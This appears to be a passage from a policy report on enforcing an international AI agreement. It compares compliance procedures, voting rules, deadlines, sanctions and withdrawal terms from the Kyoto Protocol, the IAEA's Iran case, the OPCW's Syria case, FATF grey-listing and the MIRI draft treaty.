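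Under the UN climate convention's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2005), the expert teams that reviewed countries' emission reports could start a case by raising a question. A party could also report itself, or accuse another party if it supplied corroborating information. The branch that received the case then had three weeks to dismiss complaints that were trivial, badly supported or unrelated to the treaty.

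The facilitative branch's first case stopped at this stage. South Africa had submitted a complaint on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, about industrialised countries that were late with a report on their progress. UNFCCC's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the deliberations in the facilitative branch* (2006) describes how the branch began its examination on 31 May 2006, met again on 20 June and could not reach a consensus. The next day its members voted electronically, but adopted neither a decision to proceed nor a decision not to proceed.

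The voting rule made this outcome likely. If consensus failed, a decision needed a three-quarters majority of the members voting, or eight votes in a full branch of ten. Dropping a case took as many votes as pursuing it. Suppose each member judges independently and has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The branch will then reach the right answer 68 per cent of the time, almost never reach the wrong one, and decide nothing in the other 32 per cent of cases. If six votes were enough, it would be right 97 per cent of the time and wrong less than 1 per cent. Members who follow their governments' interests do not vote independently, and a bloc of three can then block any decision. An AI agreement could avoid this deadlock with a rule that a complaint goes forward unless a majority rejects it.

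Many suspicions never become complaints. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Some treaties let one party demand a challenge inspection at a site it suspects, but they report that states have tended not to do so when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Accusing such a state is politically risky, and the accuser may need the patron's goodwill for something else. They therefore suggest that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, without a government having to make an accusation. This is a good answer to the political problem, but the trigger would have to allow for many innocent anomalies, and it works only where monitors already have data.

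Outsiders have exposed some of the most serious breaches. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group made Iran's hidden nuclear work public in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offers whistleblowers asylum, anonymous channels and protection for their families, and voids any contract that forbids them to report. By the draft's estimate, a few hundred people are probably critical to frontier development, so a report from one of these engineers could reveal more than satellite monitoring. But a small secret project staffed by loyal people may produce no whistleblower.

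### Asking for an explanation

Most suspected breaches should first be raised as a question to the party concerned. Under the MIRI draft, that party must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the clause, allows ten days. Kyoto's enforcement branch gave countries six weeks to answer its questions, which was reasonable for emission inventories that governments compile once a year.

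A government that already keeps records of large training runs can report what a cluster is doing within five days. A state that has only just set up its safety institute may need that long to find out whom to contact. The support phase should therefore include practice requests, and the agreement could accept a partial answer on the fifth day if the state lets inspectors in while it prepares the rest.

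The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, handled questions under the START nuclear treaties through a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts, which met in private and decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that this channel resolved disputes under the first START treaty. It did much worse under New START, the successor in force from 2011. By August 2022, when Russia stopped inspections, the commission had not met since October 2021. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. A consultative commission can clear up misunderstandings between governments that want the treaty to last, but either side can disable it by staying away. An AI agreement should therefore let a case advance to the next stage automatically if the party does not answer in time.

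### Investigating without exposing everything

If the explanation leaves doubts, inspectors have to look more closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* arranges the possible responses in order of severity, from clarification to partial penalties. Each response reveals more about the party's technology than the last. In a routine check, an automated test might report only whether a workload complied. In a focused investigation, inspectors would sample more chips, interview more staff and run new tests at the suspicious site. Because such an investigation is intrusive, an honest party has a reason to keep tidy records.

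If doubt remains, the tests could report more detail. But even a few kilobytes might leak a valuable algorithm, so the developer's own relevant employees would examine its declarations next. Foreign inspectors would read the code only as a last resort.

The order is sensible, but a party could stay on the lower steps by creating a series of small ambiguities, none of them enough to justify a penalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, when the evidence is suggestive. Governments may find it hard to defend a penalty decided by chance. They could instead keep a record of unexplained anomalies, so that a third within a year opens a full investigation even if it would not have done so alone.

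Refusal to cooperate is also evidence of a breach. The same work notes that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state obstructs them, and that a treaty can make obstruction itself a breach. The MIRI draft goes further and presumes that any unauthorised AI development over its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so investigators don't have to prove intent, which they could rarely do. But under this rule, a university group that miscounted its training compute would face the same accusation as a secret military project. Allowing the party to rebut the presumption would be fairer and would hardly slow the decision.

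The choice of inspectors also affects whether others believe the findings. In the two-party treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, the parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. Treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. These figures come from a two-day research event and a modest sample, and they show what states have chosen, not what worked best. Still, a neutral inspectorate's finding is harder to dismiss as a rival's invention. But such an inspectorate would have as much trouble hiring as national institutes do, because international weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A shortage of inspectors could delay investigations despite the treaty's deadlines.

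### Hearing, decision and appeal in the Kyoto committee

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch worked much like a court. Its ten members served as individuals and needed legal experience. An accused country could send representatives, call experts and ask for a hearing, which was normally public, but had to leave before the members deliberated. The branch first issued a preliminary finding with reasons, and the country could reply before the decision became final. The branch could also pass a case to the facilitative branch at any time, so a country that had failed to comply because it lacked staff could move from enforcement back to support.

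An expedited procedure applied to disputes over whether a country met the conditions for trading emission permits. The longest periods that the rules allowed, without extensions, were:

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Expedited procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country's written reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hearing, if requested | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks | No extra time |
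| Country's second reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 35 weeks | 14 weeks |

The country's replies take up more than half of both totals, so speeding up the procedure means giving the country less time to reply. This is easier to justify if the inspectors share their evidence as they collect it.

Besides the three-quarters majority, the enforcement branch needed separate majorities among members from industrialised countries and members from other countries. Usually four members came from industrialised countries and six from developing ones, so two industrialised-country members could block a finding that the other eight supported. The rule protected each group against the other, and it gave especially strong protection to industrialised countries, which were the only possible defendants.

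The branch nevertheless reached decisions. In its first case, the expert reviewers doubted that Greece could maintain its national system for estimating emissions. The committee received the case at the end of December 2007, and the branch issued a preliminary finding in March and declared Greece in non-compliance on 17 April 2008, a little over 15 weeks after the case arrived. Greece lost its right to trade emissions until it had repaired the system, and regained that right in November. The result was quick and useful, but the reviewers had already spent months on the evidence, Greece wanted to return to the market, and the duty concerned record-keeping. The branch could judge whether a country had exceeded its emissions limit only after the limit's five-year period had ended, and Canada withdrew from the Protocol before it could face such a finding.

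A country could appeal only against a finding that it had exceeded its emissions limit, and only if it believed that the branch had denied it due process. It had 45 days to appeal. The full meeting of the parties would hear the appeal at its next session, and needed a three-quarters vote to override the branch and send the case back. The decision stood while the appeal was pending. An AI agreement could usefully copy this last rule, because a party gains little from a hopeless appeal if the penalty stays in force.

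A clear way to regain lost rights may help make a strong enforcement body acceptable to the countries it could punish, which might be expected to resist it most. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of campaign groups, notes that a group of industrialised countries outside the EU fought hard for clear rules on regaining lost rights, and takes this as a sign that they expected to be fully bound.

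### What the Paris Agreement kept

The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced this system with a single committee of twelve experts, which the treaty requires to be facilitative, "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case on its own only for plain omissions, such as a missing emission plan or mandatory report. It needs the country's consent to take up a report that is seriously inconsistent with the rules. It can talk to the government, help it find funding, recommend an action plan and publish findings of fact, but it cannot rule on whether a country has met its own target.

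Governments made this retreat because the negotiators of the Paris Agreement wanted every country to take on duties, including China and the United States, whose government could not count on Senate approval. Kyoto's enforcement branch had applied only to industrialised countries. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement. An AI committee with the same powers as the Paris committee could announce that a state had failed to file its annual safety report. If the state filed a report that concealed an oversized training run, the committee could not say so without the state's consent.

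### Iran and the Security Council

In the nuclear regime, one body decides whether a state is in breach and another decides whether to punish it. IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two-year terms. The board decides most compliance questions by majority vote, and no member has a veto. It can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members blocks the action.

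The Iranian opposition group made its disclosures in August 2002. Inspectors visited the enrichment site at Natanz in February 2003, and by that November the agency had reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The board did not refer the case, because Iran had just agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. Iran restarted part of its programme in August 2005. The board formally found it in non-compliance that September and voted on 4 February 2006 to report it to the Security Council, three and a half years after the disclosures. The first UN sanctions followed in December.

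Much of the delay was deliberate. The suspension limited what Iran could do while inspectors worked, and the three European governments hoped for a settlement. But the suspension was voluntary, so Iran could end it whenever it was unhappy with the talks.

In a 2015 settlement, Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had confirmed in its reports that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits. A state that is punished even after inspectors have cleared it has less reason to let them in again.

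On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. In August, Britain, France and Germany started the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 deal, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

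Snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto. After a complaint, the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop their return. Snapback worked as written, although Iran, Russia and China disputed its legality. The same design would suit a staged AI agreement, whose members could approve a set of consequences in advance and require a vote to stop them rather than to start them.

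### Where the MIRI draft could deadlock

MIRI's draft gives the main decisions to an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. All of the council's own decisions require consensus, including approving a challenge inspection and finding a violation. Once the council approves an inspection, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours to a team that both it and the complaining party accept. The council can then demand extra monitoring, order a party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from sabotaging computers to air strikes.

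For most countries this procedure would be fast, since a site could be open to inspectors within about a week of the first question. In a dispute between the two council members, it could stop completely. If the United States suspected a Chinese laboratory, China would have to approve the inspection and then agree that it had broken the rules. The draft sets no deadline for the council to rule and provides no appeal. To address this, each power would also use its own intelligence services, with full access to the data that the treaty's technical body collects. This may well let the United States discover a Chinese breach, but it would not produce a finding that others can rely on.

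When the council cannot agree, the remaining remedy is for any party with credible evidence to take protective action as a last resort, which the council reviews only afterwards. Because that review also needs consensus, the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike. The draft sets deadlines in hours and days to encourage parties to wait for a ruling before they act, but the deadlines help only if parties can expect a ruling.

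Two powers of this size would probably not join a treaty that let others order sanctions against them. They might accept a division like the one in nuclear agreements, where a panel of independent experts establishes the facts by majority vote and governments decide how to respond. A veto over the response would be a serious weakness, but a veto over the inspection would be worse, because the other parties would not learn whether their concerns were justified.

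The draft's appendix describes a gradual path to such a treaty, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and early research on verification. They would then add secure communication channels, annual confidential disclosures and advance notice of major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them before the full agreement took effect. The two governments could use the early stages to practice exchanging questions and answers, while an unsatisfactory reply would lead to a meeting rather than a penalty. But the stages apply to the agreement as a whole and include no rule for moving a single party from support to enforcement.

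### A time budget

Deadlines can be compared with the speed of AI progress. One common measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can manage. If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over a procedure of t months. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow eightfold during a 12-month procedure and 64-fold during a 24-month one. A time horizon of two hours would become 16 hours after one year and 128 hours after two.

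The four-month figure comes from several readings of METR's data. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time rather than half. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* in June. METR's own update that January had estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, but about seven months over the longer period since 2019. The choice makes a large difference:

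| Length of procedure | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weeks (Kyoto, expedited) | 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 35 weeks (Kyoto, ordinary) | 6.7-fold | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 12 months | 17-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | about 290-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |

At the four-month rate, time horizons would grow more than a thousandfold in the time between the disclosures on Iran and its referral to the Security Council. This is not a forecast, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and so cannot tell whether the best models are still on the trend. The tasks also mostly involve software, and an eightfold longer horizon does not mean eight times the danger. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use a looser measure, cycles of 6 to 24 months in which AI capabilities change enough to make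 inspection methods out of date. Even at the slow end of that range, inspectors would end a two-year procedure with methods written for the previous generation of systems.

The formula can also be used to set a deadline. If the parties want the frontier to advance by no more than 50% during a case, the decision must come within 0.58 doublings, which is about ten weeks with a four-month doubling time and 52 days with the fastest estimate. The timetable below fits within the 52-day limit. It is an illustration that combines the better features of existing designs, and no government has proposed it.

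| Step | Who acts | What it takes to proceed | Who can block | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A party, the inspectors, a whistleblower or an automatic alert | A specific and credible sign | Nobody | 0 |
| Clarification | The accused party | An unconvincing answer, or none | Nobody | 5 |
| Investigation | The inspectorate | Reasonable suspicion | A majority of the expert panel | 26 |
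| Hearing | The accused party and the inspectors | Evidence that both have seen | Nobody | 40 |
| Decision | A panel of ten experts | The standard of proof agreed in advance | Five of the ten | 50 |
| Appeal | A separate panel | A serious procedural fault | Nobody, and the decision stands meanwhile | 80 |

Three weeks is short for an investigation that has to produce two independent findings, a safeguard that may be needed when breaches are rare. The two teams would have to work at the same time. They could feasibly determine whether a cluster exceeded a training limit, if the records already exist. It would be much harder to settle whether a new model has a dangerous ability, or whether a government tried hard enough to pass a law. The ordinary 35 weeks of the Kyoto procedure would do little harm in the dispute over the law, but a decision about a dangerous ability sometimes cannot wait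 even 50 days.

### Pausing while the inquiry runs

The obvious interim measure to protect the other parties is to pause the suspected training run until investigators have finished. A developer can save a run and resume it later, so a mistaken pause destroys little. Inspectors can check fairly easily that a declared cluster is off, but a pause does nothing about undeclared clusters.

A pause is still expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a rent of $2 an hour for one advanced chip, an Nvidia H100, in one of its calculations. At that rate, leaving 100,000 of them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days. The lost lead may matter more than the money. A developer a month ahead of its closest rival would lose that lead in a 30-day pause, which gives the rival's government a strong reason to make an accusation.

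The MIRI draft does too little to prevent either overlong pauses or vetoes of necessary ones. Its technical body may pause a training run that shows worrying abilities for as long as it considers necessary, yet the United States or China could veto the order. The draft's rule for emergency changes is better. The head of the technical body can tighten a computing threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Pauses could work the same way. The head of the inspectorate could order one for 14 days, with an extension only if a majority of the expert panel sees new evidence.

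The agreement would need an annual limit on pauses as well as a time limit for each one, because a rival can keep making new accusations. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. If a treaty let any single party demand an inspection and attached a two-week pause to each, a rival could stop a country's leading developer for 280 days of the year. The panel could lift the annual limit for strong new evidence.

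Drafters could also deter false accusations. A complaining state might deposit money that compensates the developer if the panel finds that the complaint was made in bad faith. Or it might have to pause comparable runs of its own during the inquiry, so that it gains no lead. The second rule would strongly deter abuse between the United States and China, but it would not deter a state with no frontier developers, which could complain on an ally's behalf. It might also discourage a government with a real suspicion from complaining. For that reason, it should apply only to pauses that a party requests, not to those that inspectors order on their own evidence.

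Pausing one training run affects a developer and its investors, but withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks already use can harm people who have no part in the dispute. The head of the inspectorate could therefore have the power to stop training without the panel's approval. Shutting down a working service would require evidence of serious danger from the model itself, and the panel's approval within a day or two.

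## Choosing sanctions, and keeping parties from leaving

When an expert panel has found a breach and the party has not corrected it, the other governments must decide which sanctions to impose. Research on AI agreements gives them little help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats the response to non-compliance as a separate question, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves enforcement out of its scope. Treaties in other fields offer more experience, but much of it is discouraging. Some penalties came years late, and one no longer had a target after the offender left the treaty.

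### Six measures, from mild to severe

A sanctions ladder for AI could include the measures below. The speeds are rough judgements for measures that the parties agreed on in advance.

| Measure | Who can impose it | How fast it bites | Whom else it hurts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding of breach | The expert panel | Days to months | Firms that need foreign investors | The panel publishes a new finding |
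| Closer monitoring | The inspectorate | Weeks | Developers with trade secrets | A set number of clean checks |
| Loss of votes or benefits | The meeting of the parties | At once for votes, at the next payment for grants | Staff and projects that depend on the grants | The inspectorate confirms agreed steps |
| Limits on chips and cloud access | States that host chip makers and cloud firms | Days for cloud access, years for chips | Universities, hospitals and the sellers | Exporters restore licences in stages |
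| Loss of market access | Each importing state or bloc | Weeks to months | Customers who rely on the services | Importers reopen after a clean review |
| Wider economic sanctions | Governments, or the UN Security Council | Months to years | The general population | A fixed expiry date, unless the parties renew them |

The treaty's own bodies can publish a finding, order more inspections and suspend a member's voting rights. Only governments can stop chip exports or close a market, and their own companies will bear part of the cost. But governments can keep these trade restrictions in place after the offender leaves the treaty, whereas a state that has decided to leave will lose its vote anyway.

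Closer monitoring is barely a penalty, but it needs a clear end or it will become permanent. If each monthly check has a 50 per cent chance of catching a continuing breach, a party still in breach would pass six in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, so six clean months would be a reasonable point to stop.

The parties should also be able to skip steps. If they waited 90 days after each of the first five measures, they would need 450 days to reach the last one. METR's time horizon would grow about thirteenfold in that time if it doubled every four months. A party that files its reports late can start with the first measure, but one that hides a large training run should face chip and cloud limits as soon as the panel rules.

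### What a public list can cost

Publicly naming a state can cost it money even if no government imposes a penalty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and publishes two lists of countries that fall short of them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, describes how countries end up on these lists.

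Legal, police and financial experts visit the country and rate both its laws and how well they work, which often takes more than a year. If the results are poor, the country has a year to deal with its main deficiencies. If it does too little, the FATF works with it on an action plan and puts it on the "grey list" once it commits to the plan. The FATF puts a country that will not commit on the "black list", and may move a grey-listed country there if it makes too little progress within a year. It can extend these deadlines. The FATF asks other governments to apply extra checks and countermeasures to black-listed countries.

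This resembles staged enforcement triggered by a failed review, except that a country goes on a list even if it cooperates fully with its action plan.

Kida and Paetzold estimated how grey-listing affects a country's capital inflows. Their main analysis used quarterly data for 2000–2017 from 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list. Investors may leave a country for the same reasons that get it listed, such as weak government, so they started with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a machine learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to predict capital inflows and once to predict listing, then put every variable either run selected into an ordinary regression. They found that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent.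 A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

The estimate depends on which quarters count as the listing. Kida and Paetzold's main figure covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. With one quarter on either side, the estimated fall in inflows is 4.8 per cent. Listings also make up only about 0.7 per cent of their observations, and lasso cannot control for unmeasured factors. When they tracked inflows quarter by quarter, inflows dropped sharply and then recovered, so the loss may not last.

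Other studies disagree about the size of the effect, and some earlier ones found little or none. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the IMF paper's figure. According to the same study, the effect is hard to measure partly because firms may adjust during the evaluation, which makes the change at listing look smaller. Even the low estimate is a large sum for a measure that doesn't require any government to impose a sanction.

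None of these figures shows that listing makes countries comply. Kida and Paetzold's tables suggest that improvement is often temporary, since 11 of the 19 countries on the grey list in February 2021 had been listed before and removed. The FATF also changed its test in 2012–13, from mainly checking whether a country had the right laws to checking whether those laws worked. An AI agreement should apply the stricter test from the start, lifting a sanction once a country's safety institute has tested models rather than when its parliament has voted to create the institute.

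The costs also fall on people who did not write the laws. Kida and Paetzold found that, among loans, trade credit and similar flows, private flows fell by 3.8 per cent of GDP and official flows by 0.9 per cent.

Banks react to the FATF's lists because they can get into serious trouble for handling criminal money. At first, companies would have no similar reason to react to an AI safety list. The parties could create one by requiring cloud providers and chip sellers to make extra checks on customers in listed states. Being listed would then worry a government that wants foreign companies to build data centres, but it would hardly worry one that can finance its own.

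### Syria's lost votes

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a short series of escalating measures in one article (reproduced in *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The executive council first asks a state to correct a problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the full conference of the parties can suspend its rights. If a breach seriously damages the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend joint measures by the parties, and it refers the gravest cases to the United Nations.

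The convention's governing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), went through all of these steps with Syria. Investigators had concluded that Syrian aircraft dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020, the council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the parties adopted OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons by the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021), which suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office.

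Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 34 abstentions and 15 votes against, including Russia's and China's. The convention requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. Had abstentions counted, support would have been 64 per cent and the motion would have failed. Drafters of an AI agreement should copy this rule, because many governments will prefer to abstain than vote against a powerful state.

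The suspension had no visible effect on Bashar al-Assad's government. In OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use and the Threat of Future Use* (2023), the parties noted that Syria had completed none of the required measures by November 2023. They then recommended that each state, under its own laws, stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and manufacturing equipment. This came more than six and a half years after the attacks. Syria was already under heavy American and European sanctions, so the recommendation's effect is impossible to isolate.

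Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government amended Syria's declaration, helped the inspectors and took the first steps towards destroying the remaining weapons. The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026).

The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure before regaining its rights and privileges. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the parties instead let the council decide when to restore them based on "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. They were probably right to be flexible with a government that had inherited the offence. An AI agreement could include this flexibility from the start, by returning a party's votes when it admits inspectors and follows an agreed plan, and keeping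 the export limits until the plan is complete.

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension of those rights as largely symbolic. A government willing to use nerve gas in a civil war was never likely to stop just to keep its vote. Losing a vote would matter more in an AI agreement whose members regularly vote on important questions, such as where to set the training limit.

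### Chips, markets and wider sanctions

Cloud providers can close an account within a day, but an embargo on chips leaves the offender with all the chips it already has, so it threatens a state's future position but cannot stop a training run already under way. If a state replaces its chips evenly over four years, it will still have three-quarters of them after a year without imports, and a run that used to take three months would take four. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets a much higher standard, under which verification and enforcement together might make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long, which would stretch the three-month run to more than 25 years.

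Export controls are also less effective if buyers elsewhere can resell the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes supporting them with a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers and limits on how many chips factories may produce. The register and checks would help isolate one offender, but a production limit would reduce the supply for everyone, including states that comply. To spare hospitals and universities, exporters could still license small quantities of chips and offer remote access for approved work. They should also restore cloud access first, since they can withdraw it again if the party returns to violating the agreement.

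A large importing bloc could refuse to let firms from the offending state sell AI services to its citizens. This would hurt a developer that earns much of its revenue abroad, but also the hospitals and businesses that use its models. It would do little against a developer that publishes its model weights. The ozone treaty's trade limits are an encouraging precedent, but they covered goods that customs officers could see. The bloc might also face complaints under trade law, so the parties should agree when they join not to challenge measures the panel has approved.

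Wider economic sanctions have the weakest record against a determined government. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Security Council sanctions are also hard to lift, because any permanent member can veto the resolution that would end them. An expiry date would remove this problem, but the parties would then need to agree again each time they wanted to extend the sanctions.

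### Kyoto's postponed penalty

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty looked strict on paper. For every tonne by which a country exceeded its emissions limit for 2008–12, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. It would also have to write a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell emission permits in the meantime.

The extra 0.3 tonnes worked like interest on a loan. If the deduction came five years after the excess, the rate was about 5.4 per cent a year. A government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would value the later loss of 1.3 tonnes at only 0.77 tonnes today, so it would gain by exceeding its limit.

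Countries also had to negotiate their allowances for the next period. A country that expected a deduction could ask for a larger allowance to offset it, or refuse any limit. Japan and Russia stayed in the Protocol but took on no limits for 2013–20, and the amendment that set the new limits entered into force only on the last day of 2020.

Canada's emissions were far above its limit under the Kyoto Protocol, and it chose to leave. It gave the required year's notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended. The final accounting for that period continued until 2015, after Canada had left, so Canada never faced a ruling on its emissions, and no other party penalized it for leaving.

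A penalty for breaking an AI agreement should take away something the party already has or that other states control. Lowering the party's training limit in the next treaty would repeat the Kyoto Protocol's mistake, because the party could avoid the penalty by not joining that treaty.

### How much notice a leaving party should give

Canada's exit suggests that withdrawal should be slow, but a party may also have a legitimate reason to leave quickly. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The signatories would need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that state. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements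 in a survey he cites. He would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI afterward. *Article XV* of a related draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, also has the leaving state acknowledge that its cooperation helps the parties avoid using the treaty's Article XII against it. These terms would suit a government that has lost interest in the treaty, but a government that leaves because it wants to build dangerous AI will not help certify that it is unable to.

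The danger Finke describes comes from outside the agreement and threatens all the parties, so they could respond to it together. The agreement could let them raise the training limit by an emergency vote if an outside state approaches it, while still requiring 12 months' notice from a party that withdraws on its own. Each government would then have less control over its own position, and some would refuse to join on those terms.

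Drafters also need to stop an accused party from leaving before the panel rules. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a party involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, as Finke describes in his survey of withdrawal clauses. An AI agreement could similarly keep a party bound until the panel has decided any open case against it. Without a time limit, rivals could keep a party from ever leaving by filing one complaint after another, so the extension should cover only cases that began before the party gave notice of withdrawal or shortly after. If a case takes at most 80 days including the appeal, even a four-month notice period leaves about 40 days to start a case that will finish before the party leaves.

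States that leave and return should also face consequences. The United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and then gave notice that it would leave again. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that American foreign relations become deeply unstable when presidents leave and rejoin major agreements at will. An AI agreement could require a returning state to pass a full compliance review and pay its missed contributions before it gets its vote back.

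### What a leaving party gives back

A state could join an AI agreement, accept chips and training, and then leave with both. American nuclear cooperation agreements address the same problem by giving the United States a right to reclaim material and equipment if the recipient tests a bomb. That right is hard to enforce if the recipient refuses to return them. Under an AI agreement, chips would also lose much of their value during a dispute, and the training given to evaluators could not be taken back.

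Lending testers and providing remote access to computers avoids most of this problem, because the other parties can end both on the day a withdrawal takes effect. For grants, each party could pay a deposit when it joins and lose it if it leaves while a case is open. The deposit would have to be small for poor states, and no realistic sum would influence the United States or China.

The parties should apply the same export rules to states that leave as to states that never joined. Otherwise a party could escape chip limits by withdrawing. The limits should depend on conduct, so that a non-party can keep buying chips if it accepts inspections and stays below the training limit. This is fairer to small countries that had no part in writing the agreement. However, an excluded state with enough money may develop its own chip industry, and the parties would then permanently lose their influence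 over it.

North Korea's case shows that leaving a treaty does not protect a state from sanctions. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the Security Council still imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006, but by then it already had the bomb. Under an AI agreement, sanctions would have to begin when a state gives notice that it is leaving, or at the latest when it stops admitting inspectors.

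### Who could sanction the United States or China?

The United States and China host most frontier AI development and control much of its supply chain, and either can veto UN sanctions. Even the FATF's lists have mostly affected smaller economies. Neither the United States nor China appears in Kida and Paetzold's table of countries listed between 2000 and 2017.

Some smaller states have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments, with those of Japan and South Korea, could in principle slow either power within a few years. But all four rely on American military support, so they are very unlikely to act against the United States. The United States already withholds advanced chips from China, which leaves less to threaten China with.

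#### Mutual suspension

The two powers could instead sanction each other by suspending their own compliance. General treaty law already permits this after a serious breach. Suspension needs no vote, takes effect at once and can end when both sides return to the rules.

Mutual suspension would not deter both sides equally. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose one side cheats undetected for six months and gains six months of progress while the other stands still, and then both resume at the same speed. If China cheats, the gap shrinks to one month and the United States has a strong reason to resume. If the United States cheats, the gap grows to 13 months and the threat of Chinese competition weakens. Mutual suspension therefore works best against the state that is behind, unless the leader fears the race itself.

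Suspension also takes away the protection that other countries joined to get. The injured party could limit the damage by only matching the breach. If its rival trained at three times the limit for two months, it could do the same, and then both would return to the limit. But the injured party would then be responding to one dangerous training run with another, which makes no sense if a single run could cause a catastrophe. For the most serious duties, it should suspend something else, such as joint research, chip sales or access to its market.

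#### Chips that need both sides' consent

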